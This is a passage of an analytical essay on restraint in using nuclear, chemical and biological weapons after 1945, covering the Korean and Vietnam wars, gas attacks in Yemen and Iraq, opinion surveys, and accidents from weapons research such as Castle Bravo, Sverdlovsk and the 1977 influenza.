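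General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, repeatedly asked for authority to use atomic weapons, and in December 1950 he sent a list of targets that would have needed 34 bombs. Truman never gave him the authority. In April 1951 Truman did send nine complete bombs across the Pacific in case China or the Soviet Union widened the war, and he dismissed MacArthur within days. The historian Roger Dingman argued in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988) that sending the bombs helped Truman win the Joint Chiefs' support for the dismissal.

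The reasons officials wrote down were mostly practical. In November 1950 Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, reported that Korea offered few suitable targets for atomic bombs. He thought that bombing Chinese cities would probably bring in the Soviet Union, and that using atomic weapons would turn the peoples of Asia against the United States. In the autumn of 1951 American bombers flew practice atomic raids over North Korea with dummy bombs. The exercise showed that commanders could rarely find large groups of enemy troops in time to hit them.

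Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to use the bomb. In February he suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target. General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, doubted in March that atomic weapons would achieve much against troops dug in along a front of 150 miles. He also pointed out that the ports of Pusan and Inchon, through which the Americans supplied their army, were ideal targets for a Soviet bomb. In May the National Security Council nevertheless accepted a plan to expand the war if necessary, including extensive atomic attacks on China. Eisenhower worried most that Soviet aircraft might retaliate against Japanese cities, which had almost no defences. The armistice came in July, before he had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

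These papers make it hard to call the Korean War a case without a threat of nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union could not have harmed America as much as America could have harmed China, but it could have badly damaged Japan and the ports the American army used. The documents also make it doubtful that Eisenhower had ruled out using atomic weapons.

### Vietnam

In the spring of 1954 communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and French and American officials discussed using American nuclear weapons to save it. A group of Pentagon planners thought three small bombs would be enough. The army staff concluded that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of ground troops needed to win the war as a whole. Eisenhower later told his biographer Stephen Ambrose that he had rejected the idea because Americans could not use those awful things against Asians for a second time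 in less than ten years. He said this long after the event, and the records from 1954 suggest he was less sure at the time.

In 1964 Lyndon Johnson told an audience in Detroit that no country had used a nuclear weapon for nineteen years, and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order. He was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had talked carelessly about such weapons, so the speech helped him politically as well as expressing what he believed.

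Four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, wrote the most detailed military analysis, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, which they finished in March 1967. They estimated that replacing the conventional bombing of the North with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year, because troops and supplies moved in small groups under the forest. American bases were crowded and fixed, so if the Soviet Union or China had supplied America's opponents with about a hundred small nuclear weapons, a coordinated attack could have destroyed the American ability to fight in Vietnam. The scientists did the study partly because they had heard officials talk casually about using such weapons. They left out moral questions because they thought military arguments would be more persuasive.

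That analysis applied less well to Khe Sanh, a remote base where North Vietnamese troops besieged about 6,000 marines early in 1968. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. He wrote in his memoirs that hardly any civilians lived nearby and that a few small nuclear weapons might have sent Hanoi a message. In February Washington ordered him to stop the planning because officials feared the press would find out.

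Four years later Nixon's own recording system captured him telling Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than attack North Vietnam's dikes. Kissinger replied that it would be too much. Nixon told him to think big but gave no order to use it. Historians differ on whether he was serious.

### How scholars read the same documents

Tannenwald, the leading theorist of the nuclear taboo, notes how often officials in these papers mention public revulsion, world opinion and the bomb's special status, even when they resent having to consider them. She also stresses how little nuclear planning there was for Vietnam. She argues that leaders judging only by results would have commissioned careful studies before deciding. Johnson's government stopped the Khe Sanh study before it was finished.

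The political scientist T. V. Paul, who prefers the word "tradition" to "taboo", explains restraint more by self-interest in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He argues that leaders feared for their country's reputation and did not want to set a precedent that others might follow. Such a tradition grows stronger with each year of non-use, but a leader who thinks the stakes are high enough may still break it. Other critics give more weight to Soviet and Chinese retaliation and to the shortage of targets, and treat the remarks about morality as secondary.

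The critics are more convincing on Korea. Eisenhower, Collins and Nitze discussed targets and Soviet reprisals in detail, and the council eventually approved an atomic plan. Tannenwald's case is stronger on Vietnam, because the usual objection about targets was weak at Khe Sanh and Washington stopped the study before learning whether the weapons would work. But the fear of a leak shows only that officials expected an outcry, which is also compatible with Paul's account. Retaliation was a possible concern too, since by 1968 the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and China had tested a hydrogen bomb.

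In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) attribute American restraint in the two wars to memories of Hiroshima, fear of escalation, concern for reputation, and worry about seeming racist by using the bomb on another Asian people. That list is probably right, but the American documents don't show which of these motives would have been enough alone, because they nearly always appear together.

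### Poison gas in Yemen

Egypt sent troops to North Yemen in 1962 to defend a new republic against royalist tribes supplied by Saudi Arabia. The royalists sheltered in mountain caves that ordinary bombs could not easily reach. In June 1963 Egyptian aircraft dropped gas on the village of al-Kawma, killing about seven people. The gas raids became deadlier in 1967. Egypt bombed the village of Kitaf in January, killing well over a hundred people, and attacked several more villages in May. The raids killed an estimated 1,500 people in total. The agents were mainly mustard gas and phosgene, both used in the First World War.

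The victims of Egypt's gas attacks had no aircraft and usually no masks, and neither they nor Saudi Arabia had chemical weapons. Egypt had joined the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas, and it denied using any. Saudi Arabia took the matter to the United Nations, where Secretary-General U Thant said that the facts were in dispute and that he was powerless to act. Red Cross doctors examined victims in May 1967 and found evidence of poison gas. Washington was slow to complain because it was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and did not want a discussion of the Protocol. No government imposed a serious penalty on Egypt.

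Egypt behaved differently towards Israel, which might have retaliated. It used no gas in the war of June 1967, though this is weak evidence because Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the first morning. But Egypt also used none in October 1973, when the fighting lasted nearly three weeks and its army was at one point in serious trouble. This difference fits the view that fear of retaliation was the main restraint.

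### Iraq's chemical war

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, but by 1983 it was defending itself against massed infantry attacks and began using mustard gas on a large scale. In 1984 it added tabun, becoming the first state known to have used a nerve agent in battle. Many Iranian soldiers had no protective equipment, or had masks that did not seal over their beards. Gas killed thousands of them and left tens of thousands with lasting injuries. It also proved militarily useful. By 1988 Iraqi commanders were combining gas with artillery and armoured attacks to retake lost ground.

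On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured. The attack killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. Iraq also gassed dozens of Kurdish villages in 1987 and 1988.

Iran had few further ways to retaliate. It was already firing missiles at Iraqi cities and attacking along the whole front, and it had no chemical arsenal when Iraq's gas attacks started. It began a chemical weapons programme during the war, as it admitted in 1998. Iraq and the United States claimed that Iran used gas too, but Joost Hiltermann, who investigated the claims for *A Poisonous Affair* (2007), found no convincing evidence for them. Iranian leaders gave religious reasons for refusing to reply in kind. If they were sincere, Iran is one of the better examples of moral restraint in the period, because it was losing soldiers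 to a weapon it was learning to make. But its programme may have been too late and too small to be of use.

United Nations experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun in March 1984. The Security Council condemned chemical warfare but did not name Iraq until two years later. The United States also condemned the attacks and restricted exports of some chemicals, but it restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984 and in 1988 was still giving it intelligence on Iranian positions. After Halabja, American officials suggested that Iran might have been partly responsible. Most governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than about the use of gas. Hiltermann argues that Iraq learned from their silence that it could go further, and the growing scale of the attacks supports his argument.

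Iraq still had chemical weapons in 1991 but did not use them against the American-led coalition it was fighting or in the missiles it fired at Israel. The American government had refused to rule out a nuclear response. Bennett found no evidence that President George H. W. Bush seriously considered one or authorized plans for it. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoirs that the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, had asked him to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. Powell found that damaging a single division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein could not have known that the threat was mostly empty. Fear of a nuclear response may not explain Iraq's restraint, however, since coalition troops had good protective equipment and Iraq's army collapsed within days.

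Egypt and Iraq showed that the chemical taboo Price described could not by itself stop a government that saw a military advantage and expected no punishment. The taboo still had some influence, since Egypt always denied using gas and Iraq denied it until July 1988, which suggests that both expected other countries to disapprove.

### Whether biological weapons were too useless to use

Soldiers had good reasons to dislike biological weapons besides the delay before victims fall ill, which is almost two weeks for smallpox. Sunlight kills many microbes within hours, rain washes them out of the air, and a change of wind can blow them back. An attacker has to vaccinate its own troops, which may warn the enemy. The attacker may also be unable to occupy the ground afterwards. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

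Japan learned during its war with China that biological weapons could also harm its own troops. It spread plague, cholera and other diseases against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. In 1942 Japanese soldiers advanced into a region that Japan's biological unit had contaminated. A Japanese prisoner told the Americans that more than 1,700 of the soldiers had died, mainly of cholera.

These objections explain why a general would not want germs for an imminent battle, but they apply much less to attacks on distant cities, where a few days' delay matters little to the attacker. Anthrax is also unlikely to start an epidemic at home. In trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, the United States exposed monkeys on barges to microbes sprayed from aircraft, and found that one aircraft could infect animals over a very large area. The Soviet government knew the same drawbacks and still prepared to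 make anthrax by the ton. Either its planners thought that the weapons had a strategic use, or the scientists and officials who profited from the programme persuaded them.

Crop diseases are the best test, because most of the usual objections do not apply to them. They cannot infect soldiers, and a delay of some weeks doesn't matter if the aim is to ruin a harvest. The United States had stockpiled the fungus that causes rice blast and was trying to destroy rice in Vietnam, where neither the guerrillas nor Hanoi could have replied in kind. Yet it used chemical herbicides and left the fungus in storage. Practical reasons could explain this choice without a taboo, since the herbicides worked faster and stayed roughly where pilots sprayed them, while a fungus might have spread to the fields of allies such as Thailand.

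Military drawbacks therefore explain much of the restraint on the battlefield, but not all the restraint elsewhere. A country with nuclear weapons also had little need for biological weapons to destroy a city. Leaders so rarely faced a situation in which a biological weapon was the best one available that it is hard to judge how strong their moral objections were.

### What people say in surveys

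Because the historical cases are hard to interpret, political scientists have turned to survey experiments. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a fictional crisis and compare the answers. The fictional crisis can leave out the complications of real cases by describing an enemy without nuclear weapons and a strike that is sure to work.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked about 750 Americans to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did. Opponents of nuclear use mostly feared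 setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave respondents a much harsher choice. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015; Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives its size as 620. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and a land war follows. The president can either send the army on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or destroy an Iranian city. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the bombing. The small difference, 11 percentage points, is a rough measure of the public's aversion to nuclear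 weapons as such.

In another version, the nuclear strike would kill two million civilians, and 60 percent said they would approve of it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). This figure is not directly comparable with the 56 percent, because approving of a president's decision is easier than preferring it oneself. According to the same article, 46 percent of Americans in 2015 thought the bombing of Japan had been right, down from 85 percent in 1945. People seem to condemn the bomb more readily when asked about history than when they have to weigh it against the lives of their own soldiers.

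Slovic and colleagues repeated the Iran story in the autumn of 2024 with 2,957 Americans and varied how many soldiers would die if the land war went on.

| Expected American deaths in the land war | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when the expected loss was only 100 soldiers, more than a fifth of respondents chose the bomb. Support for nuclear use also depended on the options offered. When people could choose only between the land war and a nuclear strike that would kill two million, 27.6 percent chose the strike. When the same people were also offered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000, 40 percent chose one of the two strikes, because the smaller one now looked merciful.

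Americans may have become a little less willing to use the bomb since 2015, but the 50 percent figure comes from 198 people, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. The participants came from an online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, not a representative sample. In both studies, at least a large minority was prepared to kill huge numbers of civilians in a war that America was going to win anyway.

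Joshua Schwartz found something similar in the United States and India. He reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear strikes on hypothetical targets, even when another country carried them out. These targets also had no nuclear weapons.

Other results are less bleak. In a 2025 UMass Amherst survey of Americans with military training, 62 percent favoured a rule allowing nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. Sagan and Valentino have also tested which arguments change people's minds when they hear both sides. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a summary of their 2025 study by CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports that warnings about precedent lowered support for nuclear use, even after respondents heard the counterarguments. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects.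 The difference fits Paul's idea of a tradition better than the idea of a taboo.

### From the public to the president

These surveys fairly test whether most Americans today hold a taboo in the strict sense, and most appear not to. They are much weaker evidence about Truman, Eisenhower or Johnson. Respondents are not responsible for the result, and the scenario states that the bomb will end the war, which no general could promise in Korea or Vietnam.

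Public opinion could still have influenced presidents. In an experiment reported in *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked British members of parliament, and British and American government employees who worked on policy, to imagine advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops. In all three groups, participants who read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response were significantly more willing to recommend one than those who read that support was low. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion had a clear effect only on the British officials. Smetana and colleagues also note earlier research that found strong aversion to nuclear use among officials, even when it offered a large military advantage.

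Leaders may well have held back because they expected voters to be horrified, whether or not voters would have been. But fear of voters is unlikely to have been Truman's main reason, because he was more cautious than many of them. In November 1951 a Gallup poll found that about half of Americans favoured using atomic bombs on military targets in Korea.

### Predictions and results

| Case | Fear of retaliation predicts | A taboo predicts | Military usefulness predicts | What happened |
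|---|---|---|---|---|
| American monopoly, 1945–49 | Caution, because the Soviet army could take Western Europe | Little, because the taboo had hardly formed | No use: too few bombs to win quickly | No use |
| Korea, 1950–53 | Caution, because of Soviet bombs | No use, and reluctance to plan for it | Little use: few targets | No use, but an approved plan |
| Vietnam, 1954–72 | Caution, increasing after China's test in 1964 | No use, even at Khe Sanh | Little use, except perhaps at Khe Sanh | No use, and Washington stopped the Khe Sanh study |
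| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Use | No use | Use against people in caves without masks | Repeated use |
| Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88 | Use | No use | Use | Use on a large scale |
| Egypt against Israel in 1973, Iraq against the coalition and Israel in 1991 | No use | No use | Uncertain: the enemy had masks | No use |
| Biological weapons in the superpowers' wars | Use against weak enemies | No use | Little use in battle, some against crops | No confirmed use |

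Fear of retaliation and military usefulness together explain all the chemical cases, whereas a taboo alone cannot explain why chemical weapons were used in Yemen and Iraq. The explanations are harder to separate in the nuclear cases. Fear of retaliation can explain all three if it includes fear of Soviet reprisals against American allies. A lack of good targets can also explain them, though Khe Sanh is doubtful. The taboo may have added to the other motives in Vietnam, but no nuclear case clearly requires it as an explanation. Fear of retaliation is weakest as an explanation for restraint with biological weapons, because neither the Viet Cong nor the Afghan resistance could have retaliated in kind.

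Several closed or incomplete archives could change this. If the full American planning papers on Khe Sanh showed that officers expected nuclear weapons to break the siege at little risk, Johnson's refusal would be strong evidence of a taboo. Soviet and Chinese records of what Moscow promised its allies in 1953 and 1968 would show whether the retaliation that American officials feared was real, although only American papers can show how much they feared it. Egypt's military files might explain why it did not use gas in the 1973 war. Researchers have published only some of the recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings that American forces captured in 2003, and the rest may contain his reasons for holding back in 1991. For biological weapons, the most useful records would be the Soviet General Staff's war plans, which Russia has not released, and any request by a commander in Afghanistan to use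 such weapons, along with the reply.

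## How dangerous the research itself was

A government that never uses a weapon can still cause a disaster by developing it. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to ask whether testing it might kill everyone on Earth. In 1977, a virus that had almost certainly been stored in a laboratory freezer spread around the world.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the first reactions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who soon concluded that this could not happen. Arthur Compton, who directed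 the wartime work on plutonium, was more alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

The fullest written argument is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report from August 1946, a year after the first test. In it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller pointed out that the fire could spread only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost it. The main loss was radiation. Electrons in air this hot give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei, and most of that energy escapes because the air is transparent to it. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the fire would go out as long as this ratio stayed above one.

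Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used worst-case assumptions: any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react, and all the energy released would stay where it was. Even under these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, and was only slightly above one at roughly 100 billion degrees.

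No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The physicists considered a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. By a rough calculation, heating it would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. In a ball that large, the escaping light would also collide with hot electrons and carry away even more energy.

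The physicists nevertheless ended the report by saying that they could not exclude some "less simple mode of burning", and that they wanted further work because their argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. They found that the oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

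### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo bomb, tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons. The physicists who designed it had expected about 6 and thought the yield would fall between 4 and 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work.

The Castle Bravo bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that about 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers wanted because it produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium fuses easily with deuterium. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would do nothing. But a very fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium and helium and release another neutron, so most of the lithium they had assumed was inert also acted as fuel.

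Fallout covered 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It reached Marshall Islanders and American servicemen as well as the Japanese trawler whose crew came home with radiation sickness. The trawler's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Americans evacuated the people of Rongelap only after two days, and many of the children there later developed thyroid tumours.

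The Bravo designers tried to predict the most likely yield. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons covered uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but not the possibility that they had left one out. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit, so most of their possible mistakes would have exaggerated the danger. They could have overlooked a reaction too, which is why their closing doubts were reasonable, but that reaction would also have had to release energy faster than radiation carried it away. A calculation made in advance is therefore more trustworthy when its conclusion holds under the worst assumptions than when it depends on a complete list of what can happen. This matters most when a mistake would leave nobody alive to correct the figures and test again, as American scientists could after Bravo.

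### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Physicists chose when to explode a test bomb, but a pathogen can escape from a laboratory on an ordinary working day. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported laboratory escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 29 killed someone. The true number of escapes is probably higher, since laboratories have reasons not to report accidents.

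In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology institute there. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against the American biological weapons programme, reviewed the intelligence for the US government. Files published by the National Security Archive show that he was sceptical of it. After meeting Soviet doctors in 1988, he and several colleagues thought the meat explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

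Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues were able to investigate the outbreak in Sverdlovsk from June 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The researchers instead compared a list of 68 dead, which the government had used to compensate families, with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and survivors. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

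The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty had probably been within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages further along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away, and bad meat would not explain why the human cases and animal deaths lined up with the wind.

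This is very strong evidence that anthrax escaped from Compound 19, although it does not show what went wrong there. The usual account, which Dhawan and colleagues repeat, is that someone removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. The number of deaths is less certain. Meselson's team could not interview people inside Compound 19, and other estimates reach 105 or more.

The release may have been tiny. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* puts the lowest estimate at several milligrams of spores. Anthrax is not contagious, so only people who had breathed in the spores died. The wind blew towards the edge of the city rather than over its centre. Officials gave out antibiotics and vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible, but vaccination began only in mid-April, when most of those who died were already ill.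 Another strain might have been harder to treat. Soviet scientists had genetically modified anthrax, but *A Bacillus anthracis genome sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 autopsy specimens* (2016) found no sign of engineering in the Sverdlovsk strain.

### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans in 1957 and reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977. It appeared next in the Soviet Union, and then almost everywhere. Influenza viruses change continually as they spread, but this one was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. It must have been stored for most of the intervening years, and the only plausible place is a laboratory freezer.

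How the 1977 H1N1 virus got out is still disputed. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a biological attack, a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial. They find little to support an attack. A laboratory accident is possible, but a single leak would not easily explain why the virus appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time. Soviet and Chinese laboratories also told the World Health Organization that they had not worked with H1N1 for a long time, if ever, but this is weak evidence because they had good reason to deny it.

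Rozo and Gronvall favour the vaccine trial as the source of the 1977 virus. In early 1976 a different H1N1 virus, from pigs, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The United States began preparing to vaccinate its whole population, and other countries started their own research. Some vaccines contain live, weakened virus, which can regain its strength. Researchers also sometimes test a vaccine by deliberately infecting vaccinated people. Many samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of a virus that someone has tried to weaken. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu later told a colleague, Peter Palese, that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

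Chu's statement is second-hand and no published Chinese document confirms it, but the timing fits. Genetic differences among the samples suggest a release about a year before the first detection, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024). Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, conclude that fear of an H1N1 pandemic caused the real one. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the pig virus, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. Whether the virus leaked from a laboratory or spread from a trial matters a lot for safety rules, but in either case researchers started the epidemic.

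Nobody made a reliable count of the deaths. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. That rate comes from American records, and it would mean roughly 210,000 deaths in a world population of about 4.2 billion. A commonly quoted figure of 700,000 would require a rate of about 17 per 100,000. That is possible, since many countries had worse medical care than the United States and recorded influenza deaths poorly. But another influenza virus was circulating at the same time, and it might have killed some of the same people anyway.

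No precaution stopped the virus from spreading. At the US Air Force Academy, 76 percent of the cadets fell ill within nine days. Fairly few people died, because the strain was mild and most people over about 26 were immune, since they had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957.

### Smallpox at Aralsk and Birmingham

In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three of them died. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak. It became widely known only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas announced a translation of the official investigation in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*. They thought an open-air weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island might have started the outbreak.

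The first patient had been netting fish on the deck of a research ship, the *Lev Berg*. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories, argued that the ship had come too close to the island and that the wind had carried the virus to the ship, according to the laboratory's *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that a retired Soviet general, Pyotr Burgasov, had already told a Moscow newspaper about a smallpox test, a research boat within 15 kilometres of the island, and unexplained deaths in Aralsk.

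This case is much weaker than the one for Sverdlovsk because it depends on the movements of one patient, who might have caught the disease in a port. The Associated Press's *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia* reported that some experts were openly sceptical when Zelicoff presented it. Burgasov is also a poor witness, since he had defended the story about contaminated meat at Sverdlovsk. But his account of Aralsk was an embarrassing admission and matches the ship's route, so a weapons test seems the more likely source.

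The source of the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, is much clearer. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She fell ill in August and died a month later, after infecting her mother, who survived. The virus matched a strain in use at the laboratory, although investigators never proved how it reached her. An official inquiry blamed an air duct, but a court was not convinced. Smallpox had also escaped from a London laboratory in 1973, killing two people.

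Health workers contained both outbreaks by isolating patients and vaccinating people around them. In Aralsk they vaccinated almost 50,000 people within weeks. This works because smallpox patients usually become infectious only once they are visibly ill, and vaccination soon after exposure can still prevent the disease. Many people were also immune before the outbreaks. That immunity faded as countries stopped routine vaccination after smallpox was eradicated, but the Soviet programme kept making the virus for weapons. Many more people would have been susceptible if the virus had escaped in 1990 than in 1971.

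### Fallout and the test ban

Scientists recognized early that nuclear explosions might contaminate the air far from the site. Reines's *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, written for Los Alamos in March 1947, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the atmosphere. Later nuclear tests gave almost everyone on Earth a very small dose of radiation.

Scientists estimate deaths from fallout by adding up everyone's dose and multiplying the total by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. In 1993 the United Nations committee on radiation put the total dose from atmospheric nuclear tests at about 30 million sieverts, of which people will have received 7 million by 2200. At a 5 percent risk per sievert, that would mean 350,000 deaths by 2200 and 1.5 million in total. Most of the later deaths would come from carbon-14, which remains radioactive for thousands of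 years. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning group, estimated in 1991 that fallout would cause 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually.

All these figures depend on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Regulators generally use that assumption, but nobody can test it at doses this low. Even in 1963, the peak year, fallout added only about a twentieth to the average person's natural radiation dose. If very small doses are harmless, the true number of deaths is far lower. The totals over thousands of years also depend on how many people will be alive and whether they will still die of cancer.

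Public fear of fallout grew after Bravo. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954. By 1958 more than 11,000 scientists had signed a petition organized by the chemist Linus Pauling, and volunteers in St Louis soon began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in autumn 1958 while they negotiated.

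The three governments could not agree on inspections, which the Americans and British wanted because a small underground test can look like an earthquake. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, and in 1962 atmospheric tests released more energy than in any other year. The Cuban missile crisis then made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty still allowed underground tests. This removed the dispute about inspections, because each side could detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

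### Whether the world came through unscathed

The 1977 influenza came closest to being a catastrophe. An estimate of 700,000 deaths is 300,000 short of a million, and undercounting in poor countries could account for the difference, but an estimate of 210,000 is far short. Deaths from fallout exceed a million only if one accepts the assumption about tiny doses and counts deaths over many centuries, which is longer than the definition allows.

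The world avoided the wars and plagues that people feared, but hazardous research probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them through an influenza virus that seems to have come from an attempt to prevent an epidemic. None of the four explanations for the good outcome fits this case well. Deterrence was irrelevant, secrecy probably hid the virus's origin, and restraint failed because nobody heeded the warning in April 1976. The virus was mild by luck, but it still spread.

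### What limited the damage

| Event | Limits that people had planned | Limits that nobody had planned |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | A remote site, and a danger zone that was too small | Few people lived downwind |
| Sverdlovsk | Antibiotics and vaccination, too late for most victims | Anthrax is not contagious, and the wind blew away from the city centre |
| 1977 influenza | Perhaps an attempt to weaken the virus | A mild strain, and older people's immunity |
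| Aralsk | An isolated test site, quarantine and vaccination | Patients are visibly ill when most infectious |
| Birmingham | Quarantine and vaccination | The same |

Planned measures worked best against smallpox, largely because doctors had spent years fighting the natural disease. At Sverdlovsk, the measures meant to keep anthrax inside the building failed, and most of the city escaped because anthrax rarely spreads between people and the wind was favorable. Soviet institutes also worked with several contagious agents, and the same failure with one of those could have been far worse.

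Some of these judgements could change if governments opened their records. The logs of Compound 19 would show how much anthrax escaped and whether there had been smaller leaks before. A record of a smallpox test on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the summer of 1971 would settle most of the argument about Aralsk. Chinese military files on the 1976 vaccine trials could show which virus the researchers used and whether they noticed it spreading. If samples of that virus survive, a laboratory could compare them with the 1977 strains.

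## What can be inferred from a single history without catastrophe

Even if governments opened all these files, historians would learn how particular accidents happened but not how likely a catastrophe had been. That likelihood is easiest to estimate for nuclear war, because nobody could have overlooked one. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons for 42 years, from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the Soviet collapse in 1991, and never fought a nuclear war.

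### What 42 years without nuclear war rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear war was *p* every year, and the outcome of one year had no effect on the next. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 42 years is then (1 − *p*)⁴².

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 42 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
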